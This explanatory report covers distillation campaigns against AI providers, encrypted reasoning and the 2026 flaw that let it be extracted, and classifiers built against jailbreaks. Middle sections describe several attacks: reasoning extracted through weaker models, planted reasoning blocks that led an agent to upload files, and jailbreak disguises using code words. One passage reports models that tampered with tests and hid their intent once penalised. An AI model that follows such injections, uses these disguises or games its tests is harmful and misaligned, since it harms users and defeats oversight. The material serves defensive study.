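DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some of its prompts, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This would produce reasoning to train on even if the provider hid the model's original reasoning.

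The laboratories reached Claude through companies that resell access. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching schedules and thousands of variations on one prompt.

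Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions. It cited IP addresses and request metadata, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are fairly specific, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records.

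None of the three laboratories had responded publicly or answered reporters' questions when TechInformed covered the accusations. *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article in The Insider, reports that China's commerce ministry has since rejected similar claims by US agencies as having no factual or legal basis, and has threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies.

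The news aggregator ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the total alleged in February. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%.

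### Bought conversations and rerouted requests

A laboratory can obtain a model's answers without having its own account. Many businesses build products on hosted models and keep records of their users' conversations, which a laboratory can buy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of conversations from legitimate accounts. ClawBeat's summary also mentions transcripts bought from resellers.

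This trade is hard for a provider to stop. The requests come from real people with real tasks, so the traffic contains no distillation pattern for a classifier to detect. A provider can forbid its customers to sell conversations, but the sale happens later, between two other companies, so the provider is unlikely to notice it.

Someone who buys logs can't choose the tasks and gets only as much of the model's reasoning as the original customer received. But real requests may be better training material than invented ones. The people who wrote them may have included private code or personal details without expecting another company to train on them.

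Moonshot used a more direct method, according to Anthropic's September report. The Insider, citing Bloomberg, says Moonshot used 5,380 fake accounts to secretly pass nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot also used the answers to train Kimi. If these accounts are right, Kimi's users unknowingly sent their messages to an American company and supplied the tasks for the distillation.

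### Sharing information between providers

A laboratory can divide a distillation campaign among several providers so that each sees only part of it. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the version of the report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

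Cybersecurity companies already share information about attackers in this way. If one provider identifies a fraudulent network, the others can search their own traffic for the same payment details or internet addresses.

Competition law also limits what the companies may share with each other, because they are rivals. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* says they were unsure how much the current rules allowed and wanted clearer guidance from the US government. The government's AI Action Plan proposes an information-sharing centre that would partly address distillation. Some caution seems justified, because providers that agree on which customers to block could also use the arrangement to keep out an innocent competitor.

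### The dispute over distillation

The dispute is over whether a company may distil someone else's model without permission. Almost everyone involved accepts distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that frontier developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, Meta did this with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop.

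Providers argue that a competitor who distills their models gets the results of expensive research for a fraction of the price and can then undercut them. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. That figure depends on how many users of the cheaper models would otherwise have paid American prices, which is hard to know. Providers also argue that distilled models may lack safeguards, and Anthropic adds that distillation lets Chinese companies get around US export controls on advanced chips.

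Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation in an essay in August 2026. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that the US can't lead in AI if it restricts such learning. Meta has a commercial interest in this position, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in theirs. It has struggled to keep up with those companies and was releasing an open-weight model the same day.

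Organisations outside China have also distilled others' models. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names Alpaca, which Stanford researchers trained on an OpenAI model's answers, as one of the first examples. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Tom's Hardware also raises the charge of hypocrisy, since OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from websites.

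That charge weakens the providers' claim that using someone's work without permission is always theft. It doesn't excuse the fake identities or stolen credit cards that ClawBeat's summary lists among the distillers' methods. Neither does Zuckerberg's principle, because a right to learn from what one can observe doesn't include a right to lie to get access. An honest customer who pays for answers and uses them to train a competing model is a harder case. The customer has broken the provider's terms, but the provider has lost no data and still has its model, so "theft" is a poor description.

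The US government distinguishes between the two kinds of distillation much as the providers do. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that legitimate distillation plays an important part in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale copying is unacceptable. He made these remarks in July 2026 when he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, as The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

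### How much rivals gained

Nobody outside the accused laboratories knows how much of their models' ability came from distillation. Anthropic says the laboratories' advances depend on it "in significant part". NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) goes further, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It bases this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

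The number of answers a company collects doesn't show how much its model improved. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 300 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model. But developers teach skills such as reasoning late in training, with much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and 300 million tokens could matter a great deal at that stage.

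Another problem with the agencies' account is that it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 existed. GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1, whose low cost and strong performance started much of the argument. The agencies make a better point about that cost, noting that DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million leaves out what it would have cost to produce the distilled data independently.

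Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but that text could have come from conversations that people had posted online.

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions compared models' reasoning on 90 questions. They gave open-weight models the first few words of reasoning they had extracted from closed models. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar ways. Inkling and a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude's reasoning. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other experts criticised the lack of evidence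 and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

The most direct test would be to train two versions of a model, one with the distilled answers and one without, and compare them. Only the company that built the model has the data to do this properly, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish the result.

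## How is a model's reasoning hidden, and how well does hiding it work?

A company that distils a model can learn more from its reasoning than from its answers. An answer gives only the result, while the reasoning also contains the steps that led to it and the approaches the model tried and dropped, so a student model trained on the reasoning can imitate the method too. Providers therefore guard reasoning more closely than answers. But the largest providers still send it to customers in encrypted form, and in 2026 researchers found a way to read it.

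### From visible reasoning to summaries

OpenAI began showing summaries instead of full reasoning with its o1 models in 2024. One of its stated reasons was the option of monitoring the chain of thought. That reason needs some explanation, because a company could both monitor its models' reasoning and publish it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read the reasoning of others and flag misbehaviour, such as tampering with the tests in a programming task. This worked because plans to misbehave often appeared openly in the reasoning. When OpenAI penalised models for such reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the reasoning no longer revealed the intent behind it.

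OpenAI concluded that developers should avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. Without that pressure, however, the reasoning may break a company's own rules on what it shows to users. A company that published all of it would be tempted to clean it up through training, and could then no longer rely on it for monitoring. OpenAI suggested leaving the reasoning alone and having a separate model summarize it or remove the unacceptable parts.

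The worry about content has some basis. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning covered how thieves steal particular cars. The researchers recovered that reasoning through a flaw in the API.

But a summary can also misdescribe the reasoning. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the summary for Opus 4.8 described a methodical calculation with triangles. In the recovered reasoning, the model identified the problem as a known one and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculation. The researchers found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries without looking for them. They also found that some of GPT-5's reasoning was barely legible, with clipped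 phrases and missing words, which a reader couldn't tell from a fluent summary.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

When the airline's assistant pauses to search for flights, the model will need its earlier reasoning to continue with the results. The large providers usually have the airline hold that reasoning in an encrypted block until then, though a provider could keep it on its own servers instead.

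They appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard method that keeps a text secret and also reveals any change to it. The provider has a secret key k. For each piece of reasoning r, it picks a nonce n, which is a number it uses only once, and writes a header a, which might contain the model's name and the version of the format. It then computes

c = Enc(k, n, r) and t = MAC(k, n, a, c).

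In this notation, c is the encrypted reasoning and t is a tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute. The provider sends the airline a block consisting of a, n, c and t. When the airline sends the block back, the provider computes the tag again. If the airline has changed even one character, the two tags don't match and the provider rejects the block. If they match, the provider decrypts the reasoning and puts it into the model's input.

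The airline can therefore carry the reasoning but can't read or edit it, and the provider needs to store only the key. This description is partly an inference from the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues note that no provider had published a detailed account of its method as of July 2026.

The tag proves that the provider made the block, but it ties the block to a particular conversation only if the provider includes details of that conversation when calculating the tag. Otherwise, someone could copy a genuine block into a different conversation and it would still pass the check.

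### The August 2026 flaw

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that customers could reuse blocks out of order or in a different conversation. In a paper dated 10 August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also accepted blocks from another user's account or from another of the same company's models. Each company seemed to use a single key for all its blocks.

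Anthropic's other Claude models couldn't use reasoning from Fable 5. OpenAI's older models couldn't read one another's reasoning blocks, but its GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all earlier generations. Google's Gemini models could all read one another's blocks.

This portability let customers edit a long conversation or switch to a cheaper model partway through, and let providers reroute requests, without losing the reasoning so far.

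It also undermined the protection of the strongest models. A provider trains its best models extensively to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and often adds filters to catch attempts. Its cheaper models could read the same blocks but may have weaker defences. The researchers got a cheaper model to write out a more capable model's reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting past the capable model's defences. They estimated that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning this way would cost about $720 at one model's standard prices. A provider that monitored only its best model for suspicious requests would have missed the attack.

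The researchers had no original text to compare with what they recovered, so they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens that the API reported for 120 programming problems. The two figures were close for most problems. If the model had invented or condensed the text, the lengths would be unlikely to match so often, but the researchers accept that they couldn't verify each token this way.

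### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work so that others can study or reproduce it. These logs may contain encrypted reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, in the recovered text.

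Some of this private information was harmless, because benchmark tests often give an agent an invented person's details. But real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Another language model labelled the data, so these counts may include mistakes. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, so 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one real item.

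Careful users could leak secrets too. Of 704 sensitive items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user. In other cases, the user may have deleted a password from the visible text before publishing the log, but couldn't delete it from the reasoning block, which they couldn't read. Users sometimes caused the leak by asking an agent to remove private data from a session, because the model first listed that data in its reasoning.

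The flaw also let an attacker send false reasoning to someone else. A developer continuing another person's published session loads its old reasoning blocks along with the visible text. If an attacker has planted a block containing hostile instructions, the model treats it as its own earlier thinking. In one test, researchers asked a model for a program to edit a presentation, and the model added code that would upload the file to an outside server. In a longer test, an agent repeatedly uploaded notes about its research. Neither the user nor a monitor that reads only the visible conversation could have found the instructions beforehand.

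Green had reported the original problem to the providers in May, but by his account they didn't acknowledge that replaying blocks had any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues told Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three model providers about the wider flaw before publishing. The model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers found that their attacks no longer worked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, OpenAI's first repairs left a gap in the feature that compresses long conversations, and the company fixed the gap on 23 October.

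### Binding a block to its conversation

The fix is to add the four missing details to the associated data a: the account u, the conversation s, the model m, and a hash h of all the messages so far. The tag t then depends on all four.

When a block comes back, the provider must recompute the values in its header from the current request rather than trust the ones written there. It gets the account from the login and the model from the request, and it hashes the messages itself. It then computes the tag from these values and compares it with the tag in the block.

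| Use of the block | What no longer matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The airline continues the same conversation | Nothing | Accepted |
| A stranger finds the block in a public log and sends it | Account | Rejected |
| A customer puts it into a new conversation | Conversation and message hash | Rejected |
| A customer rewrites an earlier message | Message hash | Rejected |
| A customer sends it to a weaker model | Model | Rejected |

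Checking the conversation identifier adds little protection if customers can choose their own identifiers, because an attacker can copy one. Logging in to someone else's account is harder, and to match the message hash, the attacker needs the whole earlier conversation.

Honest customers would also run into these checks. A developer may delete old messages from a long conversation to save money, start two versions of a task from the same point, or move to a cheaper model. If the checks used a strict hash of every message, shortening a conversation would make later blocks useless.

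Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose a looser chain, which ties each block to the user, the session and the block just before it. The associated data of block n + 1 would contain

H(user ‖ session ‖ H(r_n ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1),

where H is the hash function, r_n is the reasoning in block n, ‖ means joining two values together, and the salts are extra values mixed in before hashing. To allow for deletions, the provider could arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines those below it, and keep only the one at the top. It could then check the surviving blocks and their order without storing the deleted ones. A second version of a task would become a new branch.

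The proposal would also bar the provider from accepting the same block twice. This rule seems harder to combine with the rest of the design. Customers normally resend earlier parts of a conversation with each request, and the provider would have to keep a record of used blocks to recognise them, which brings back some of the storage the design was meant to avoid.

Binding does not protect blocks that providers issued before the change. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring the old keys so that nobody can use the blocks in public logs. This would also stop businesses from resuming old sessions, so the researchers suggest a limited period in which customers could prove they own a session and have its blocks reissued.

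### Storing reasoning on the server

A provider could avoid the problem of portable blocks by keeping the reasoning and giving the customer only a random identifier. Anyone who obtained the identifier would have nothing to decrypt. The provider would still need to check that the identifier belonged to the account presenting it, because otherwise a copied identifier would work as well as a copied block.

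Panfilov and colleagues say that this design needs more storage and makes the API considerably more complex. Storage is probably the smaller problem. At four bytes per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 40 kilobytes, so a billion such pieces would need 40 terabytes before backups, which is little for a company that runs AI data centres. It would be harder to find the right piece quickly from whichever data centre handles the next request, and to delete it when a customer asks.

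Server storage also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep text that may contain its customers' secrets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* points out that encrypted blocks let OpenAI continue a task without storing readable text on its servers. Some businesses may therefore prefer to hold the block themselves.

Some providers also support deleting the reasoning after each turn. This leaves no reasoning to steal later, but the model loses its earlier thinking and may have to repeat the work.

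In all of these designs, a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. An attacker can hold a genuine conversation from their own account, leave every message intact, and ask the model for the hidden text. This request passes the cryptographic checks like any other message. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model reliably refuses to repeat it. Providers therefore need training and classifiers as well as encryption.

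### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic had already said in February that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its distillation campaign.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a larger effort against its own models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low level on 1 July. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with a pattern typical of extraction from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI later found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users, and said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. Users averaged about four requests each during the peak, so limits on individual accounts would have done little to stop it.

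In one method, the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. They were already doing this in July, before the researchers published their paper, so publishing it later wouldn't have kept the method from them. OpenAI said that nobody broke its encryption or got into its stored conversations. It also fixed a flaw that let someone who had another user's block of encrypted reasoning recover the contents.

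OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all the operators were working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI didn't say which models they targeted or how many of the users it linked to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests are therefore evidence that people tried to obtain reasoning, but they don't measure how much anyone obtained.

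Tom's Hardware reports that the rerouted Kimi requests all fell within a ten-day period. Anthropic said in its September threat report that Moonshot also saved the encrypted reasoning that came with Claude's replies and later had Claude turn it back into readable text in new sessions.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Two American companies have now separately accused people at or connected with Moonshot of using similar methods, which makes the accusation more credible than if only one had made it. But both companies compete with Moonshot, and neither has published records that would let outsiders check the attribution.

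### What the defences achieved

Anthropic described its new defences on 12 October. It said it had restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalised persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to The Tribune, the company also said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

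OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which covers its GPT-6.2 models. It trained these models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and it uses classifiers to check customers' inputs and the models' outputs. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the checks include data a model passes to its tools, since reasoning could leak there too. OpenAI also looks for coordinated groups of accounts, and in some weeks has acted against tens of thousands of them.

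Both companies measured the results themselves.

| Company's own measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | 100% (baseline) | 1–10% of the baseline |
| Anthropic: false positives from its safeguards | Not given | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI: successful attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: successful attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

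Anthropic's figures describe real traffic, which is what matters most, but they include only the extraction that Anthropic notices, so the total would leave out any tokens distillers take by switching to a method it can't detect. The false-positive rate is low, but it may still affect many people on a large service. If the rate applies to single requests, a service with ten million honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

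OpenAI's figures come from an internal test in which six attacking models adapted their attempts to the system's responses, which is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks. The attackers' success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning, from 54% to 0.2%, and by a factor of about 25 for current reasoning. An attacker who made 16,000 independent attempts would succeed about 8,600 times at the 54% rate and about 32 times at the 0.2% rate. Real attackers may do better or worse than the test models, and OpenAI would probably ban many of their accounts before they finished.

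The "before" figure comes from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the "after" figure from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single measure. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI's August repairs, yet more than half of the attacks on its earlier reasoning still succeeded. This suggests that the repairs solved only part of the problem.

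One of the new measures closely resembles the binding that Panfilov and colleagues proposed. OKdiario says that GPT-6.2's reasoning is now attached to the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can also no longer read the reasoning.

Binding prevents an attacker from moving a block, but the reasoning for the current request is already in the context of the model that wrote it, so only training and classifiers protect it. This may help explain why attacks on current reasoning still succeed more often.

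Attackers can also look for the least protected way to access a provider's models. The same protections don't necessarily apply to OpenAI models hosted on a partner's cloud, and in September the company listed extending them to these deployments as its next step.

### How much the exact reasoning is worth

These defences are worthwhile only if the exact reasoning gives a distiller much more than the answers and summaries that any customer can collect. OpenAI tested this for skills useful in cyber attacks by training two copies of the same pretrained student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy got the exact reasoning, while the other got the final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use that a customer normally sees.

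After this first stage, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario, the student with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same finding more favourably, as an advantage that "persisted at higher inference budgets".

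OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That is a fair reading if the attacker lets a model work on a problem for a long time, as a serious attacker might well do. But a well-equipped laboratory would normally carry out the second stage of training anyway, and it would then have gained nothing from the stolen reasoning when the model had less time to work. The study also measured only the extra benefit of exact reasoning. The student trained without it still learned from the stronger model, and hiding the reasoning did not prevent that.

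Even short summaries of a model's reasoning can reveal enough to help train another model. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), who sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and collected its answers and summaries. They trained another model to write long, plausible reasoning that fitted each answer and summary, and then trained a student model on this invented reasoning. The student scored 76.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

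The invented reasoning only had to show a reasonable route from the question to the answer to be useful, even if it didn't match the original. The student was a small model with seven billion parameters, and mathematics problems have answers that are easy to check, so a frontier laboratory might gain less from this method. Still, from the provider, it needs only what ordinary customers get. To stop it, a provider would have to make its summaries vaguer or drop them, and honest customers would lose the little they can see of the model's reasoning.

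### The cost to users

Charging customers for reasoning they can't read is fair in principle, because generating it takes the same computation whether or not anyone reads it. But customers can't count the hidden tokens, or see whether the model used them to work on the problem or repeated itself without making progress.

The attack by Panfilov and colleagues offers some reassurance that the bills are accurate. The text they recovered was usually about as long as the API reported, which would be unlikely if a provider were inflating its counts. The researchers assumed that the counts were accurate and used them to check the text, but a close match is evidence that both are accurate. Since the repairs, customers can no longer make this comparison.

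More seriously, users get less warning when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI found in 2025 that models often stated a plan to cheat in their reasoning before carrying it out. The provider can still watch for such plans, but a business that uses the model can't. If the airline's assistant books the wrong flight, its developers would like to know whether it misread the date, misunderstood the fare rules or ignored an instruction. They have its tool requests and perhaps a summary of its reasoning, which may describe a tidier process than the one that took place.

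Providers reply that readable reasoning would help distillers build models without safeguards, and might expose users to text that breaks the providers' own rules. They offer summaries as a compromise. OpenAI's argument about training pressure implies that users also benefit indirectly, because the company can leave the reasoning unpolished and monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Users benefit only if the company acts on what it finds. The argument is also stronger for hiding reasoning from the general public than from a business that wants to investigate its own agent's mistakes and would accept some crude or offensive text.

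Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Many more people than a small group of safety researchers could then look for problems in it. A distiller would gain less from an outdated model than from a current one, though a laboratory far behind might still find the older model's reasoning useful.

Providers have so far tended to hide more. Since early June, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has encrypted the instructions a main agent gives the smaller agents working under it. Developers who open the session history find an unreadable string where the task description used to be, so they can't check what their agent delegated. Some also report that a smaller agent doesn't get its instructions because it can't decrypt them. One developer has asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on the user's computer.

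OpenAI hasn't explained the change. The Decoder considers privacy and protection against distillation both plausible reasons, since encryption also lets OpenAI avoid storing readable instructions. At the time of The Decoder's report, OpenAI required encryption for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not for Luna, the smallest version. This is weak evidence that distillation is the concern, because users of a small model need privacy as much as anyone else, whereas a distiller would be more interested in the larger ones. OpenAI could also protect privacy with little extra effort while leaving a readable copy on the developer's own machine, so a refusal to provide one would suggest that it is more concerned about distillation.

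## How does a developer control the use of a general-purpose model it hosts?

Hiding a model's weights and reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't stop a paying customer from using it to attack a hospital's computers. To prevent that, the developer has to control what people do with the model, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a narrow one.

Engineers can make a single-purpose system safe by limiting its function. A program that only reads number plates can't write malware, whoever uses it. A general-purpose model can do both, and a harmful request may use the same words as a harmless one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request to repair the flaws, and an attacker might send it with someone else's code to exploit them. Refusing both requests leaves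 the programmer's software vulnerable, while answering both helps the attacker.

The developer therefore needs information that isn't in the request, such as who is asking, what they are working on and how often they have asked for similar things. An account that asks about flaws in a hundred companies' software in one night deserves a closer look, even though a single question about one flaw in one program is unremarkable. A developer that hosts its model can see this pattern because every request passes through its gateway.

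### Controls that depend on hosting

| Control | What the provider of a hosted model can do | Why it fails once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Find out who holds an account before allowing risky work | Nobody needs an account to run a copy |
| Usage rules passed down through application builders | Make a customer such as an airline impose the rules on its own users | A licence can contain the same rules, but the developer can't see who breaks them |
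| Classifiers | Check every request and answer | Whoever runs the copy can leave the classifiers out |
| Account bans | Cut off people who misuse the model | A copy keeps working without the developer's permission |
| Tiered access | Give vetted users a version that refuses less | Anyone can train the refusals away and have the least restricted version |
| Correction | Replace a faulty model or classifier for everyone at once | Old copies keep the fault, and attackers will prefer them |
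| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | The developer can stop offering the file but can't delete other people's copies |

Rules that an application builder has to enforce are a less direct control than the others. If an airline builds a booking assistant on the model, the provider's contract is with the airline, which has to impose the rules on its travellers and identify anyone who breaks them. The airline knows its travellers better than the provider does, but it has little reason to look for someone using the assistant to write malware. The provider can give it one by threatening its access, as OpenAI does with organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5.

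### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many requests and answers of both kinds, including translated and disguised ones, and the developers use these to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the hosted model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

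The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block, and a universal one works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need help with many steps to build a weapon and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of limited use to them.

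Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused a lot of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which was not the one those people had attacked. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

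In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model use code words, so that an answer about dangerous chemicals seemed to be about food flavourings. The classifier for answers didn't receive the request, so it couldn't decode these words.

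Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguises the researchers tried. They still worried that attackers would find disguises that weakened the model less.

Their solution was a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first check called a linear probe. As the model writes, the probe uses its activations to compute

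z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A high z suggests harmful content. The system averages z over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, since API customers don't receive the activations.

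In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. The researchers compared four designs and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real queries refused |
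|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The first design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model in 2025. On that basis, the last design would add less than 1%.

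The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused. That figure includes real attacks as well as mistakes, so the false alarm rate must be somewhat lower.

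The evidence that the last design is the hardest to break is suggestive at best. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks. Even if the new design were no better, testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

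### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
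|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the classifier catches and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful to only 16%. If the rate stayed at 0.1% but harmful requests were ten times as common, the share would rise to 49%.

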